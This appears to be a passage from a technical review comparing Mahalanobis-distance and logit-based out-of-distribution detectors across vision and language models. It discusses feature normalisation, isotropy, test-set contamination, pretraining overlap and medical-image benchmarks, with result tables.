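| Models | MD ($\beta=0$) | Mahalanobis++ ($\beta=1$) | MD, chosen $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 transformers | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| All 21 models | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 |

Most of the rule's 0.7-point gain over Mahalanobis++ on the 12 transformers comes from the two augreg models with ImageNet-21k pretraining. Normalisation makes MD about three points worse on both, and the rule's choice of $\beta$ gives almost exactly the same result as plain MD. On the other ten, the rule improves on Mahalanobis++ by only 0.2 points on average. The rule is therefore useful mainly for avoiding normalisation on models where it makes MD worse.

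The chosen $\beta$ can also perform worse than both plain MD and Mahalanobis++. On a large EVA02 transformer, it gives an FPR95 of 40.2, compared with 37.0 for plain MD and 37.8 for Mahalanobis++. On NINCO, the same $\beta$ is six points worse than plain MD.

Normalisation itself also helps much less here than in the 44-model comparison, where it lowered the average for transformers by more than six points. This is at least partly because Janiak and colleagues didn't include SwinV2, augreg2 or MIIL, which are among the transformers that benefit most.

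Differences in procedure may also contribute. Both studies list the same public checkpoint for the augreg ViT-B/16, but its accuracy is 78.5% and MD's FPR95 is 35.7 in one study, while the figures are 84.5% and 25.7 in the other. The teams may have prepared the images differently. Comparing methods within each study is therefore safer than comparing absolute figures across the two.

### Where do uneven lengths come from?

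Nobody has yet explained why augreg training produces even lengths and other recipes don't. Müller and Hein's earlier results link MD's performance to the learning rate and weight decay, but that link isn't based on measurements of length.

The training loss gives a partial clue. If we ignore the constants $b_k$, doubling the length of a feature vector doubles every difference between its logits. This lowers the loss for images the network already classifies correctly. With two classes and a logit difference of 2, the loss is 0.127. Doubling the length reduces it to 0.018, and doubling it again reduces it to 0.0003. The loss keeps falling as the vector gets longer, but by less and less, and no particular length minimises it. The length each image's feature vector reaches therefore depends on the rest of the training recipe, including regularisation, augmentation, and the size and number of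 training steps.

In a standard vision transformer, the last step before the linear layer is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to length $\sqrt d$, then multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. So the length of a ViT-B/16's features can vary between images only because the gains are uneven or the offsets aren't zero. Comparing the gains and offsets in augreg and augreg2 would be an easy test, since the two models share their pretrained weights and differ only in their fine-tuning.

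It is also unclear where feature length should be measured from. Mahalanobis++ and the exponent $\beta$ both measure it from the origin of the feature space, but in the neural collapse theory that *MahaVar* builds on, the natural centre is the average of all the training features. The choice matters because features often share a large common offset. If that offset is much longer than the differences between images, dividing by the length mostly removes variation along the offset's direction and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The same formula could then correct a serious problem on one network and do very little on another.

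## Are pretrained features more evenly spread, and would that help?

KNN probably does far worse than Mahalanobis++ on the augreg transformers because it doesn't rescale the features by their covariance. How much that rescaling matters depends on how evenly the features vary.

Features are isotropic if they vary equally in all directions, and anisotropic if they don't. One proposed explanation for the success of distance scores is that large pretrained models have more isotropic features. Simple algebra rules out much of this explanation for MD, but not for KNN.

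### How to measure evenness

The covariance matrix of isotropic features is a multiple of the identity matrix, so its eigenvalues are all equal. Three common measures describe how far a set of eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ is from that:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1}, \qquad \log\lambda_i \approx a + s\,i.$$

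The participation ratio (PR) and the effective rank $r_{\text{eff}}$ both equal $d$ if all directions have the same variance, and 1 if one direction has all the variance. (Some papers instead define effective rank through the entropy of the eigenvalues.) The third measure is the slope $s$ of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the eigenvalues. It is zero for isotropic features and more negative when the eigenvalues decrease faster.

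The table gives the three measures for some small examples, each with four directions and a total variance of 15.

| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75, 3.75, 3.75, 3.75 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 2.65 | 1.88 | −0.69 |
| 5, 5, 4.99, 0.01 | 3.00 | 3.00 | −1.86 |

The third example is more even than the second by the first two measures, but much less even by the slope. Those two measures depend mostly on the large eigenvalues, so a direction with almost no variance barely affects them.

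Papers on text models often use the mean cosine similarity instead, which averages the cosine of the angle between pairs of feature vectors:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(z_i,z_j)\right|.$$

A high mean cosine similarity shows that the features share a large common offset from the origin, not that they vary unevenly around it. If the features have similar lengths, their average has squared length $M$, and their total variance is $T$, then their mean cosine similarity is about $M/(M+T)$. The perfectly even example in the table would score about 0.9 if its centre were at a squared distance of 135 from the origin. All three examples would score about zero if they were centred at the origin.

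### The Mahalanobis distance ignores the spectrum

If the shared covariance is $\sigma^2 I$, MD becomes

$$\text{MD}(z) = \min_c \frac{\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the features are isotropic, MD is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean divided by a constant, so both rank inputs in the same order. MD can therefore beat Euclidean distance only when the features are anisotropic, and isotropy can't explain its advantage on any network.

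Isotropy might still help all distance scores to beat logit scores, but for MD there is a further problem. Suppose we replace every feature vector $z$ with $Az + h$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $h$ any fixed vector. The class means become $A\mu_c + h$ and the shared covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. The new distance to class $c$ is

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top A^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A\,(z-\mu_c) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

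Every Mahalanobis distance stays the same. The same holds for the single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, so RMD doesn't change either.

In the toy example from the first section, the classes have variances of 4 and 0.04 along the two axes. Point B lies 1 unit from its class mean along the narrow axis, so its MD is 1/0.04 = 25. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10, both variances equal 4 and the classes are isotropic. Point B now lies 10 units from the mean, but its MD is still 100/4 = 25.

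Transforming the features with $A = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ turns any network's within-class covariance into the identity matrix. Changing the final layer's weights to $A^{-\top}w_k$ and adjusting the constants $b_k$ to match keeps the logits unchanged. So every classifier has a counterpart with the same predictions, logit scores and Mahalanobis distances, but isotropic classes. The within-class spectrum alone therefore can't determine whether MD beats a logit score. MD depends on how far OOD inputs deviate in each direction relative to the training data, which no invertible linear map changes.

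Rescaling can, however, change the results of Euclidean distance, cosine similarity, KNN and length normalisation. In the toy example, point A lies 3 units from the nearest mean. Euclidean distance ranks A as more unusual than B before the rescaling, but much less unusual than B afterwards. Isotropy could therefore matter a lot for these scores.

### What the gap between KNN and the Mahalanobis distance shows

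On the ViT-B/16 augreg model, Müller and Hein found that KNN's FPR95 is 26 points higher than Mahalanobis++'s. This suggests that the normalised features are probably strongly anisotropic within classes. If they were isotropic, Mahalanobis++ would rank images by their Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, in the same space that KNN searches, and such a large gap would be surprising.

But KNN also differs in using no class labels, and Müller and Hein set $k$ to 1,000. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) tried ten values of $k$ and settled on 50. The table gives its results on six ImageNet-1k classifiers, averaged over four OOD sets.

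| Network | KNN, AUROC | MD, AUROC | KNN, FPR95 | MD, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 92.5 | 96.0 | 39.2 | 19.5 |
| Swin | 92.2 | 92.2 | 38.7 | 40.4 |
| DeiT | 85.5 | 85.0 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-50d | 89.7 | 88.3 | 48.3 | 55.7 |
| RepVGG | 87.8 | 86.1 | 51.8 | 59.4 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 85.2 | 86.6 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

MD beats KNN by a large margin only on the ViT-B/16, where a $k$ of 1,000 can't be the cause. The gap is largest on iNaturalist, where KNN accepts 35.7% of the images and MD accepts 2.1%. It is much smaller on Textures, where KNN accepts 29.4% and MD accepts 25.2%.

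Class labels don't seem to be the main reason MD beats KNN either. Ding and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on the features, without labels, and used it to estimate the probability of each feature vector. On the ViT-B/16, these estimates gave an average FPR95 of 22.8, much closer to MD than to KNN. A label-free detector can therefore do well on these features if it adapts to the shape of their distribution. Adding class labels improved the diffusion model's FPR95 to 17.1, only slightly better than MD, so MD seems to lose little on this network by modelling each class with the same Gaussian shape.

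The three convolutional networks in the table are a useful check on mean cosine similarity. Ding and colleagues point out that these networks' features are asymmetric because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. No two feature vectors can therefore be more than 90 degrees apart, which tends to make the mean cosine similarity high. KNN still beats MD on two of the three networks.

KNN and MD differ most in performance on the ViT-B/16, where they should be most alike if heavy pretraining made features more even. But uneven feature lengths may also affect MD's results on the other five networks, so comparing KNN with Mahalanobis++ is a cleaner test. The figures below are averages over the ten networks that Müller and Hein tested both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining.

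| Pretraining | KNN, FPR95 | Mahalanobis++, FPR95 | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ImageNet-21k | 61.5 | 43.3 | 18.2 | 1.42 |
| With ImageNet-21k | 41.6 | 28.4 | 13.1 | 1.46 |

Pretraining narrows the gap between the two scores by five points overall, and narrows it on eight of the ten networks. But error rates are lower for both scores on pretrained networks, and the gap hardly changes as a proportion of those errors. The comparison therefore gives no clear evidence that pretraining spreads features more evenly.

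The gap grows only on the small and base-size augreg transformers. On the base-size one, it goes from 17.5 to 26.0 points, but on augreg2, which starts from the same pretrained weights, it is only 9.3 points. A different fine-tuning recipe can therefore change the gap as much as ImageNet-21k pretraining does. MD can work well or badly when the gap is small. Its FPR95 is 28.8 on the SigLIP transformer, where the gap is 4.2 points, and 95.5 on the contrastive ResNet-50, where the gap is 2.5 points.

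### A measure that tracks the error rate

Direct measurements give some support to the idea that pretraining spreads variance more widely. In *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, an earlier version of their geometry study, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) compared eigenvalue ratios across models. Models pretrained on large datasets had higher ratios, both for all features together and within classes, which they interpret as variance spread over more directions. Fine-tuning mainly increased the separation between class means.

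They then looked for measures of the training features that predict a detector's FPR95. No single measure correlated more than moderately with MD's FPR95. RMD's results depended more on the within-class spectrum, while the single-Gaussian distance's results depended more on the spectra of all the features and of the class means.

A product of two measures worked much better. The first is the local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions the data vary in around a given point. If $r_j$ is the distance from the point to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

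$$\text{LID}_k = -\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}.$$

In a space with many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so a point's nearest neighbours tend to be at similar distances. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimated dimension of 1.4, while distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19.

The second measure is the slope $s$ of the within-class log-spectrum. The predictor is $m|s|$, where $m$ is the average local dimension, and lower values go with a lower FPR95. Across models, the predictor's rank correlation with FPR95 was 0.85 for MD, 0.72 for RMD and 0.74 for the single-Gaussian distance.

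These correlations are high, but they come from only about 20 models, many of them closely related. Even with 20 independent models, a correlation of 0.85 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.94. The researchers also considered ten spectral measures on each of three matrices, plus several estimates of dimension, which can form hundreds of products. Choosing a strong one after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its correlation.

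Janiak and colleagues explain the product as a trade-off. They argue that when the local dimension is low, classes must be tightly confined to a few directions, which means a steep slope. When it is high, the extra directions help separate OOD images, so a shallower slope is enough. But the product is lowest when the dimension is low and the slope is shallow, a combination their argument treats as poor.

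More simply, $m|s|$ can be read as a measure of how unevenly variance is spread over the directions in which the data vary locally. Along the fitted line, the variance shrinks by a factor of $e^{|s|}$ from each direction to the next, and so by $e^{m|s|}$ over $m$ directions. With $m = 20$ and $|s| = 0.005$, it drops by about 10%. On this reading, MD works better on models whose within-class variance is more evenly spread.

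Even so, evenness can't be the direct cause. Rescaling the features with $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ makes $s$, and therefore $m|s|$, zero on every model, but it doesn't change MD's results. The contrastive ResNet-50 would then have the ideal value of $m|s|$ and still have an FPR95 of 95.5.

The correlation could still be real and useful. Training doesn't apply arbitrary linear maps to the features. The same training recipe shapes both the spectrum and how OOD images deviate from the training data, so the spectrum may predict those deviations without causing them.

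### Size and stretch

The later version of the study tries to explain the link with the two factors of MD, which the researchers call size (the squared length of the deviation from the class mean) and stretch (large if the deviation points along low-variance directions). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variation of MD among ID images splits exactly into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log \text{MD}) = \operatorname{Var}(\log \text{size}) + \operatorname{Var}(\log \text{stretch}) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(\log\text{size},\log\text{stretch}).$$

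The covariance was usually negative, so the last part reduced the total on the left. That total matters for detection because ID scores that vary widely require a higher threshold. For 768 Gaussian features it would be about 2/768, so MD would typically vary by only 5% from image to image.

To isolate stretch, the researchers ran three tests:

- They rotated the deviations but kept the covariance fixed. The sizes stayed the same, while the variation in stretch changed considerably.
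- They moved each image's distribution over the directions towards the average distribution, and the variation in stretch fell to zero.
- They altered the eigenvalues without altering how the deviations were distributed over the directions, and the variation in stretch changed again.

These tests confirm that stretch depends on the eigenvalues and on the direction of each deviation, as follows from its formula. They don't show that a more even spectrum would improve a network's MD, because each test changes either the eigenvalues or the deviations and holds the other fixed, whereas a linear map of the features changes both together.

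The split between size and stretch also depends on the coordinates. In the toy example, point B has a size of 1 and a stretch of 25. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 changes these to 100 and 0.25 but leaves the MD unchanged. Rescaling with $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ makes every stretch equal to 1, so all the variation appears as size. Only the total variation of log MD is independent of the coordinates, which makes it a better candidate for a cause, although it doesn't measure where OOD images lie.

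The researchers varied $\beta$, the exponent that controls length normalisation, and tested whether the local dimension, the slope and the curvature of the log-spectrum could reproduce how this total changed. They fitted three coefficients separately for each model. The median rank correlation between the fitted and actual curves was 0.54, with an interquartile range of 0.67, so the fit was good on some models and poor on many others. The total rose with $\beta$ on a ViT and fell on BEiT v2 and CLIP, which helps explain why no single amount of normalisation suits every model.

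### Evidence from text models

Text models show why it matters which part of the features is evenly spread. Podolskiy and colleagues compared the features of a fine-tuned RoBERTa with those of a small convolutional network on requests from the CLINC150 dataset.

| Measure | RoBERTa | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two class means | 0.00 ± 0.08 | 0.35 ± 0.11 |
| Length of the class means | 19.75 ± 0.23 | 23.07 ± 1.38 |
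| Cosine between a request and its class mean | 0.96 ± 0.11 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |

RoBERTa's class means are nearly perpendicular to one another and almost equal in length, so they are spread very evenly. But Euclidean distance did far worse than Mahalanobis distance on the same features, which could not happen if features within each class varied equally in every direction. Fine-tuning can therefore produce evenly spaced classes whose features vary much more in some directions than in others.

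Evenly spread class means might help MD beat logit scores. On SNIPS, a dataset with seven types of request, some of which the team held out as OOD data, MD scored 97.6 and MSP 95.3 with RoBERTa. With the convolutional network, MD scored 87.1 and MSP 93.7. But the networks differed in much more than their class means, and MD's score with the convolutional network had a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

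Features that contain more information can improve MD, although a linear map can't. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on four text classification datasets. With the usual features, a single vector from the last layer, MD averaged an AUROC of 96.7, compared with 92.3 for Energy and 91.7 for MSP. Averaging the vectors of all words and all layers raised MD's average AUROC to 99.3.

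Nearly all of the improvement came from texts that differ in style rather than in topic. With one set of film reviews as ID data and longer reviews from another source as OOD data, MD's score rose from 69.9 to 97.6. On news articles about unfamiliar topics, it rose only from 83.4 to 83.8. The last layer had apparently lost information about style that earlier layers held.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) make the most direct claim about isotropy, the even spread of vectors across directions, in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*. They tested LLaMA language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and found that a cosine score, which compares the direction of an input's vector with those of known examples, was among the best detectors. They attribute this to isotropy. On CLINC150, the mean cosine similarity was 0.47 for the smallest LLaMA and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large.

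A value of 0.47 is still far from zero, and the paper's other results don't fit the explanation well. Without fine-tuning, cosine and MD were practically tied on the two harder tasks, with AUROCs of 92.2 and 92.1 averaged over both tasks and all four LLaMA sizes. These tasks use half of the banking or travel requests in CLINC150 as ID data and the rest as OOD data.

Cosine also worked well on RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning, scoring 99.8 with newsgroup posts as ID data, the same as on the smallest LLaMA. If all vectors point in nearly the same direction, their cosines differ very little, but detection depends only on their order. The film review results give more support to the idea that isotropy helps, since cosine scored five points below MD on RoBERTa-large (91.9 against 97.1) but only 0.1 below it on LLaMA.

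The cosine detector had its clearest advantage with very few training examples. The table shows AUROC on the banking requests for the smallest LLaMA after fine-tuning.

| Examples per class | Cosine | MD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 96.2 | 86.3 |
| 10 | 96.8 | 93.7 |
| All | 96.4 | 95.8 |

With one example per class, every example is its own class mean, so the estimated covariance is zero and MD can't distinguish between inputs. Five or ten examples per class are still far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for the model's 4,096 features. Cosine needs no covariance matrix, so it avoids this problem whether or not the features are isotropic.

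Liu and colleagues also blame anisotropy for RoBERTa's mistakes, such as accepting a question about bills as one about a bank balance. But with all the training data, MD scored 82.1 on the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and 95.8 on LLaMA. A common offset or an uneven spectrum doesn't affect MD, so neither can explain the difference. RoBERTa-large's features probably contain less of the information needed to tell similar requests apart than LLaMA's.

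In the same comparison, MD outperformed MSP by 15 points on RoBERTa-large but by only 2 on LLaMA. We would expect the opposite if isotropy gave MD its advantage over logit scores, although the two models also differ greatly in size and training.

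## How much of the advantage comes from the test sets?

The comparisons so far rest on the assumption that the OOD images show none of the training classes, which is false for many test sets. The outlier classes may also have appeared in the pretraining data, in which case a detector could be recognising familiar classes rather than detecting new ones. Either problem could favour one kind of score over another.

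### Familiar objects in the OOD images

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked about 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet-1k. An ImageNet-1k object appeared in 59.5% of the Places images, 57.0% of Species (photographs of animals, plants and fungi), 41.6% of SSB-hard and 25.6% of Textures. Only OpenImage-O (4.9%) and iNaturalist (2.5%) had few such images.

Some of these errors come from the class lists. Places has a hayfield class, for example, and ImageNet-1k has a class for hay. Others come from what happens to be in the images. The "striped" images in Textures often show zebras, which are also an ImageNet-1k class.

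A classifier can score worse for correctly recognising an ImageNet-1k object in an out-of-distribution test image. One Places photograph shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet-1k class. A vision transformer recognises the pole with high confidence, so MSP accepts the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. With a ResNet-50, which misses the pole and has low confidence, MSP rejects the image and is scored as correct.

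Simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Let $q$ be the share of test images that contain an ID object, $a$ the share of those images that the detector accepts, and $f$ its error rate on the images that really are OOD. Then

$$\text{measured FPR95} = q\,a + (1-q)\,f,$$

and removing the contaminated images lowers the measured value by $q(a-f)$. Cleaning therefore helps a detector most if it accepts the familiar images and rejects the unfamiliar ones, as a detector should.

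On Species, $q$ is 0.57. A perfect detector would accept 95% of the contaminated images and none of the clean ones, and so would score 54%. MD on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k scores 49.5%, which counts as better because lower scores are better. The published figures imply that it accepts about 75% of the contaminated images and 16% of the clean ones.

By the same calculation, a perfect detector would have an average FPR95 of about 13% or 14% on the five test sets used for most of the ImageNet averages in earlier sections. Nearly all of that would come from SSB-hard and Textures. MD's 19.7% on EVA02-L is close to this limit, so we can't learn much from these averages about which detector is best on the strongest models.

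### What cleaning does to the rankings

The table shows the FPR95 of four scores on that ViT-B/16, before and after cleaning.

| Score | Places, all | Places, cleaned | Species, all | Species, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5 | 39.9 | 66.2 | 40.7 |
| MaxLogit | 50.1 | 28.1 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| KNN | 70.4 | 53.6 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| MD | 58.3 | 32.0 | 49.5 | 16.3 |

On Species, removing the contaminated images lowers FPR95 by 33.2 points for MD and 25.6 for MSP. On Places, MD seems barely better than MSP before the removal and leads it by eight points afterwards. MaxLogit remains the best of the four there, though its lead over MD shrinks from eight points to four.

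This doesn't happen on every network. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k alone, cleaning Places lowers MSP's FPR95 by 15 points and MD's by only 4. Cleaning helps a detector more if it already rejects clean OOD images. MD accepts 90% of them on this network, so it hardly distinguishes them from the contaminated ones.

The study also tests all 26 classifiers on cleaned versions of eleven older test sets. Averaging the published figures gives an FPR95 of 55.1 for MSP, 53.2 for KNN, 52.3 for MaxLogit, 49.5 for MD and 44.9 for RMD. MD beats MSP on 19 classifiers and MaxLogit on 18. This is a better record than MD has on NINCO, so the contaminated images can't explain its lead.

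On a very strong model, however, cleaning may help the logit scores more. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, using the full and cleaned versions of the same eleven sets. Cleaning lowered the best detector's FPR95 from 22.6 to 12.2 on average. No pure logit score came first on any of the full sets, but GEN or Energy came first on three of the cleaned ones, including SSB-hard. Those three cleaned sets contain only 151 to 212 images each, so a narrow win could easily be luck.

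### Has the network already seen the outliers?

Cleaning removes images of the classifier's own classes from the test set, but it leaves in images of classes that the network learned in pretraining and no longer has an output for.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MaxLogit, objected to the CIFAR experiments because ImageNet-21k contains many of the CIFAR-100 classes, so a network pretrained on it has already learned to tell them apart from the CIFAR-10 classes. The problem is even clearer with SSB-hard, whose images come from ImageNet-21k. A network pretrained on that collection may have trained on the test images themselves, with their correct labels. Overlap is harder to rule out for pretraining collections with hundreds of millions of images, which probably include almost any common object.

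On this view, the detector recognises a known class that is missing from the classifier's list, and its score is weak evidence of how it would handle something truly new.

The usual reply is that a deployed system would have the same pretraining. If someone fine-tunes a public model on 1,000 classes and wants to flag photographs of other everyday objects, the benchmark matches that use. I think this is a fair defence of the benchmark, but it doesn't cover a newly introduced product or a fault that nobody has photographed before.

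MD and the logit scores are computed from the same pretrained features, so overlap could help both. Overlap explains MD's advantage only if it helps MD more.

Bitterwolf and colleagues collected the figures needed to check this. They used an ImageNet-21k classifier to sort NINCO's 64 classes into 55 that overlap with ImageNet-21k and 9 that don't. They tested seven networks, each with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining: a ViT, a SwinV2, two versions of DeiT3, a ConvNeXt, a BiT ResNet and an EfficientNetV2. The table averages FPR95 over the seven pairs.

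| Score | 9 classes outside ImageNet-21k: without pretraining | With | 55 classes inside ImageNet-21k: without pretraining | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.5 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 55.0 |
| MaxLogit | 73.0 | 59.8 | 70.8 | 47.7 |
| KNN | 69.7 | 52.7 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| MD | 61.7 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 54.3 |

Pretraining improves MD by 21 points on the classes outside ImageNet-21k and by 13 on the 55 classes inside it. If overlap explained MD's advantage, pretraining should help MD mainly on the overlapping classes. MaxLogit improves by 13 points outside and 23 inside, so overlap seems to help the logit scores more than the distance scores.

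The ViT-B/16, the network on which MD does best, is an exception. Pretraining improves MD on this network by 25 points outside ImageNet-21k and by 34 inside. But MaxLogit improves by almost as much in each group, so after pretraining MD leads by about 10 points in both. Overlap may well lower MD's error rate on this network, but it doesn't appear to cause MD's lead over MaxLogit.

Nine classes are very few, and the two groups also differ in difficulty. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore advise caution and conclude only that they saw no substantially different changes between the groups. I'd treat the table as decent evidence against a large effect in MD's favour, but weak evidence for any more precise conclusion.

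MD can also fail to flag a class that the model learned in pretraining. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21k recognises 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seal images, but MD failed almost completely on this class after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k.

The decisive experiment would be to repeat the pretraining without the overlapping classes but with the same number of images, then measure MD and MaxLogit again. Splitting the test classes takes less compute, but it can't separate the effect of overlap from whatever else makes the nine classes different.

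### OOD images from inside ImageNet

Even a clean OOD set usually comes from a different source than the ID images. Its photographs may differ in framing, image quality or style, and a detector could respond to those differences instead of the unfamiliar objects.

Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by finding their OOD images within the ImageNet-1k validation set, which contains labelling mistakes. For example, one photograph labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that has no class in ImageNet-1k. They started from 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image separately, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of the most similar classes. A third annotator joined them to settle disagreements.

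They kept 655 images from 522 classes as OOD. Another 962 turned out to contain an ImageNet-1k object after all, and 980 remained ambiguous.

The next table gives the FPR95 on these 655 images for all eight backbones in the study. Mahalanobis++ is MD on length-normalised features. The two DINO models stayed frozen, with only a linear layer trained on top.

| Backbone | Pretraining | MSP | MaxLogit | KNN | MD | Mahalanobis++ |
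|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 85.8 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 82.3 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21k | 78.0 | 73.6 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 76.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 78.0 | 73.1 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 70.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 78.3 | 74.4 | 83.5 | 69.2 | 69.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | label-free, then ImageNet-21k | 77.3 | 71.5 | 78.6 | 75.6 | 68.2 |
| EVA02-L | label-free, then ImageNet-21k | 70.5 | 67.8 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
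| DINOv2-g | label-free, 142 million images | 79.1 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 69.9 | 70.1 |
| DINOv3-7B | label-free, 1.7 billion images | 80.2 | 71.6 | 84.0 | 93.0 | 74.8 |

Every combination of backbone and detector does badly. The best, a length-normalised RMD on DINOv3-7B, still accepts 64.4% of the images. On NINCO, the best detector on EVA02-L accepts only 16.9%.

Plain MD has no general advantage here. Averaged over the eight backbones, its FPR95 is 78.7, about the same as MSP's 78.4 and worse than MaxLogit's 73.9. It beats MaxLogit on three backbones, all transformers, but the margin on EVA02-L is only about a point, and with 655 images the sampling error on each figure is up to two points. KNN loses to MaxLogit on all eight.

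MD looks better by AUROC, beating MaxLogit on five of the eight. On EVA02-L, its AUROC is 83.3 against MaxLogit's 72.0, although the two are nearly tied by FPR95.

Normalising the features helps again. Mahalanobis++ averages 72.1 and beats MaxLogit on six backbones. Switching from MD to RMD also improves the very poor result on DINOv3-7B, from 93.0 to 70.2, as it did on other models without fine-tuning.

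These results are consistent with some of plain MD's success on other test sets coming from differences in image style, but they don't prove it, because the images are also much harder in other ways. More than half show a close relative of the class they were mistaken for, such as another breed or a very similar instrument. The ImageNet-1k training set probably contains similar mistakes. If so, the classifiers were trained on images of these same outliers with ID labels, which partly taught them to accept these outliers.

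The labelling mistakes also affect the FPR95 threshold. A threshold that accepts 95% of the full 50,000-image validation set rejects 2,500 images. If a detector correctly flags about a third of the 655 mislabelled images, almost a tenth of the rejected images really are OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore removed the mislabelled and ambiguous images from their ID data before setting the threshold.

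In another experiment relevant to the overlap question, they tested eight models trained on images and captions, which classify an image by comparing it with class names. The best ordinary logit-type score for each model had an average FPR95 of 77.8. When they gave the models the names of the 522 OOD classes as alternatives, the average fell to 13.8.

So these models already contain most of the information needed to separate the outliers, and a detector given the names of the outlier classes can use it. In practice nobody has those names, and names of similar classes generated by a language model lowered the average only to 58.6. MD uses no outlier class names, which may be why knowledge from pretraining helps it less than the objection suggests.

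### Medical images

Medical images offer another way to reduce the overlap, since general-purpose pretraining covers stained tissue and brain scans much less well than everyday objects. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, built three benchmarks from them:

- MIDOG: sort small patches of stained tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither. The near-OOD sets contain other cancer types, in most cases from other scanners or laboratories as well.
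- PhaKIR: name the surgical instrument in frames from gallbladder operations. The near-OOD sets show other instruments or procedures.
- OASIS-3: tell brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. The near-OOD sets contain strokes, tumours and a different kind of scan.

The first two classifiers started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-1k and the third from weights pretrained on Kinetics-400, a video dataset of human actions. The team then trained all the weights on the medical task. The table shows the near-OOD AUROC.

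| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| MaxLogit | 56.6 | 40.2 | 49.5 | 48.7 |
| KNN | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |
| RMD | 52.2 | 67.7 | 71.7 | 63.9 |
| MD | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |

MD leads MSP by 25 points on average, and KNN leads it by 18. The logit scores perform close to random guessing or worse. Prior exposure to the outlier classes seems unlikely to explain these results, so distance scores can evidently beat logit scores without it.

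On PhaKIR, the logits fail because the classifier is overconfident on OOD frames. Its top probability averages 94% on frames from robotic surgery on pigs, compared with 79% on ID frames that it labels "grasper", correctly or not. The pig-surgery frames show different instruments, but their features lie mostly near the grasper class.

RMD does much worse than MD on these tasks, although it usually does better on near-OOD images. The number of classes may well explain this. With two classes, as in OASIS-3, RMD keeps only one direction, so it ignores any differences between the unusual scans and the training data in the other directions. The softmax probabilities have the same limitation.

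Gutbrod and colleagues suggest instead that medical images vary less than natural ones, which may make the feature space more cohesive. The average spread in pixel brightness is about 0.15 on MIDOG and PhaKIR, compared with 0.23 on ImageNet-1k. They also mention the small number of classes as a possible explanation, but don't test either one.

MD may often be detecting the equipment used to take these images. The OASIS-3 benchmark includes two further sets with the same two diagnoses as the training data, one from another type of MRI scan and one from another scanner. MD separates these from the ordinary test images with an AUROC of 96.3, slightly higher than its score for the near-OOD sets. By the definition used for OOD detection on ImageNet, these images are ID, so flagging them is a mistake. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that a hospital would want to know about them, because the classifier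 may not work properly on scans from unfamiliar equipment.

The distinction is clearer with the multi-layer version of MD, which also uses the network's early layers. It has the best near-OOD average of all 24 methods, 96.1, after tuning on OOD examples. On MIDOG, it almost perfectly separates a set in which the species, cell type, scanner and laboratory all change. Its performance drops sharply on a set in which only the cell type changes.

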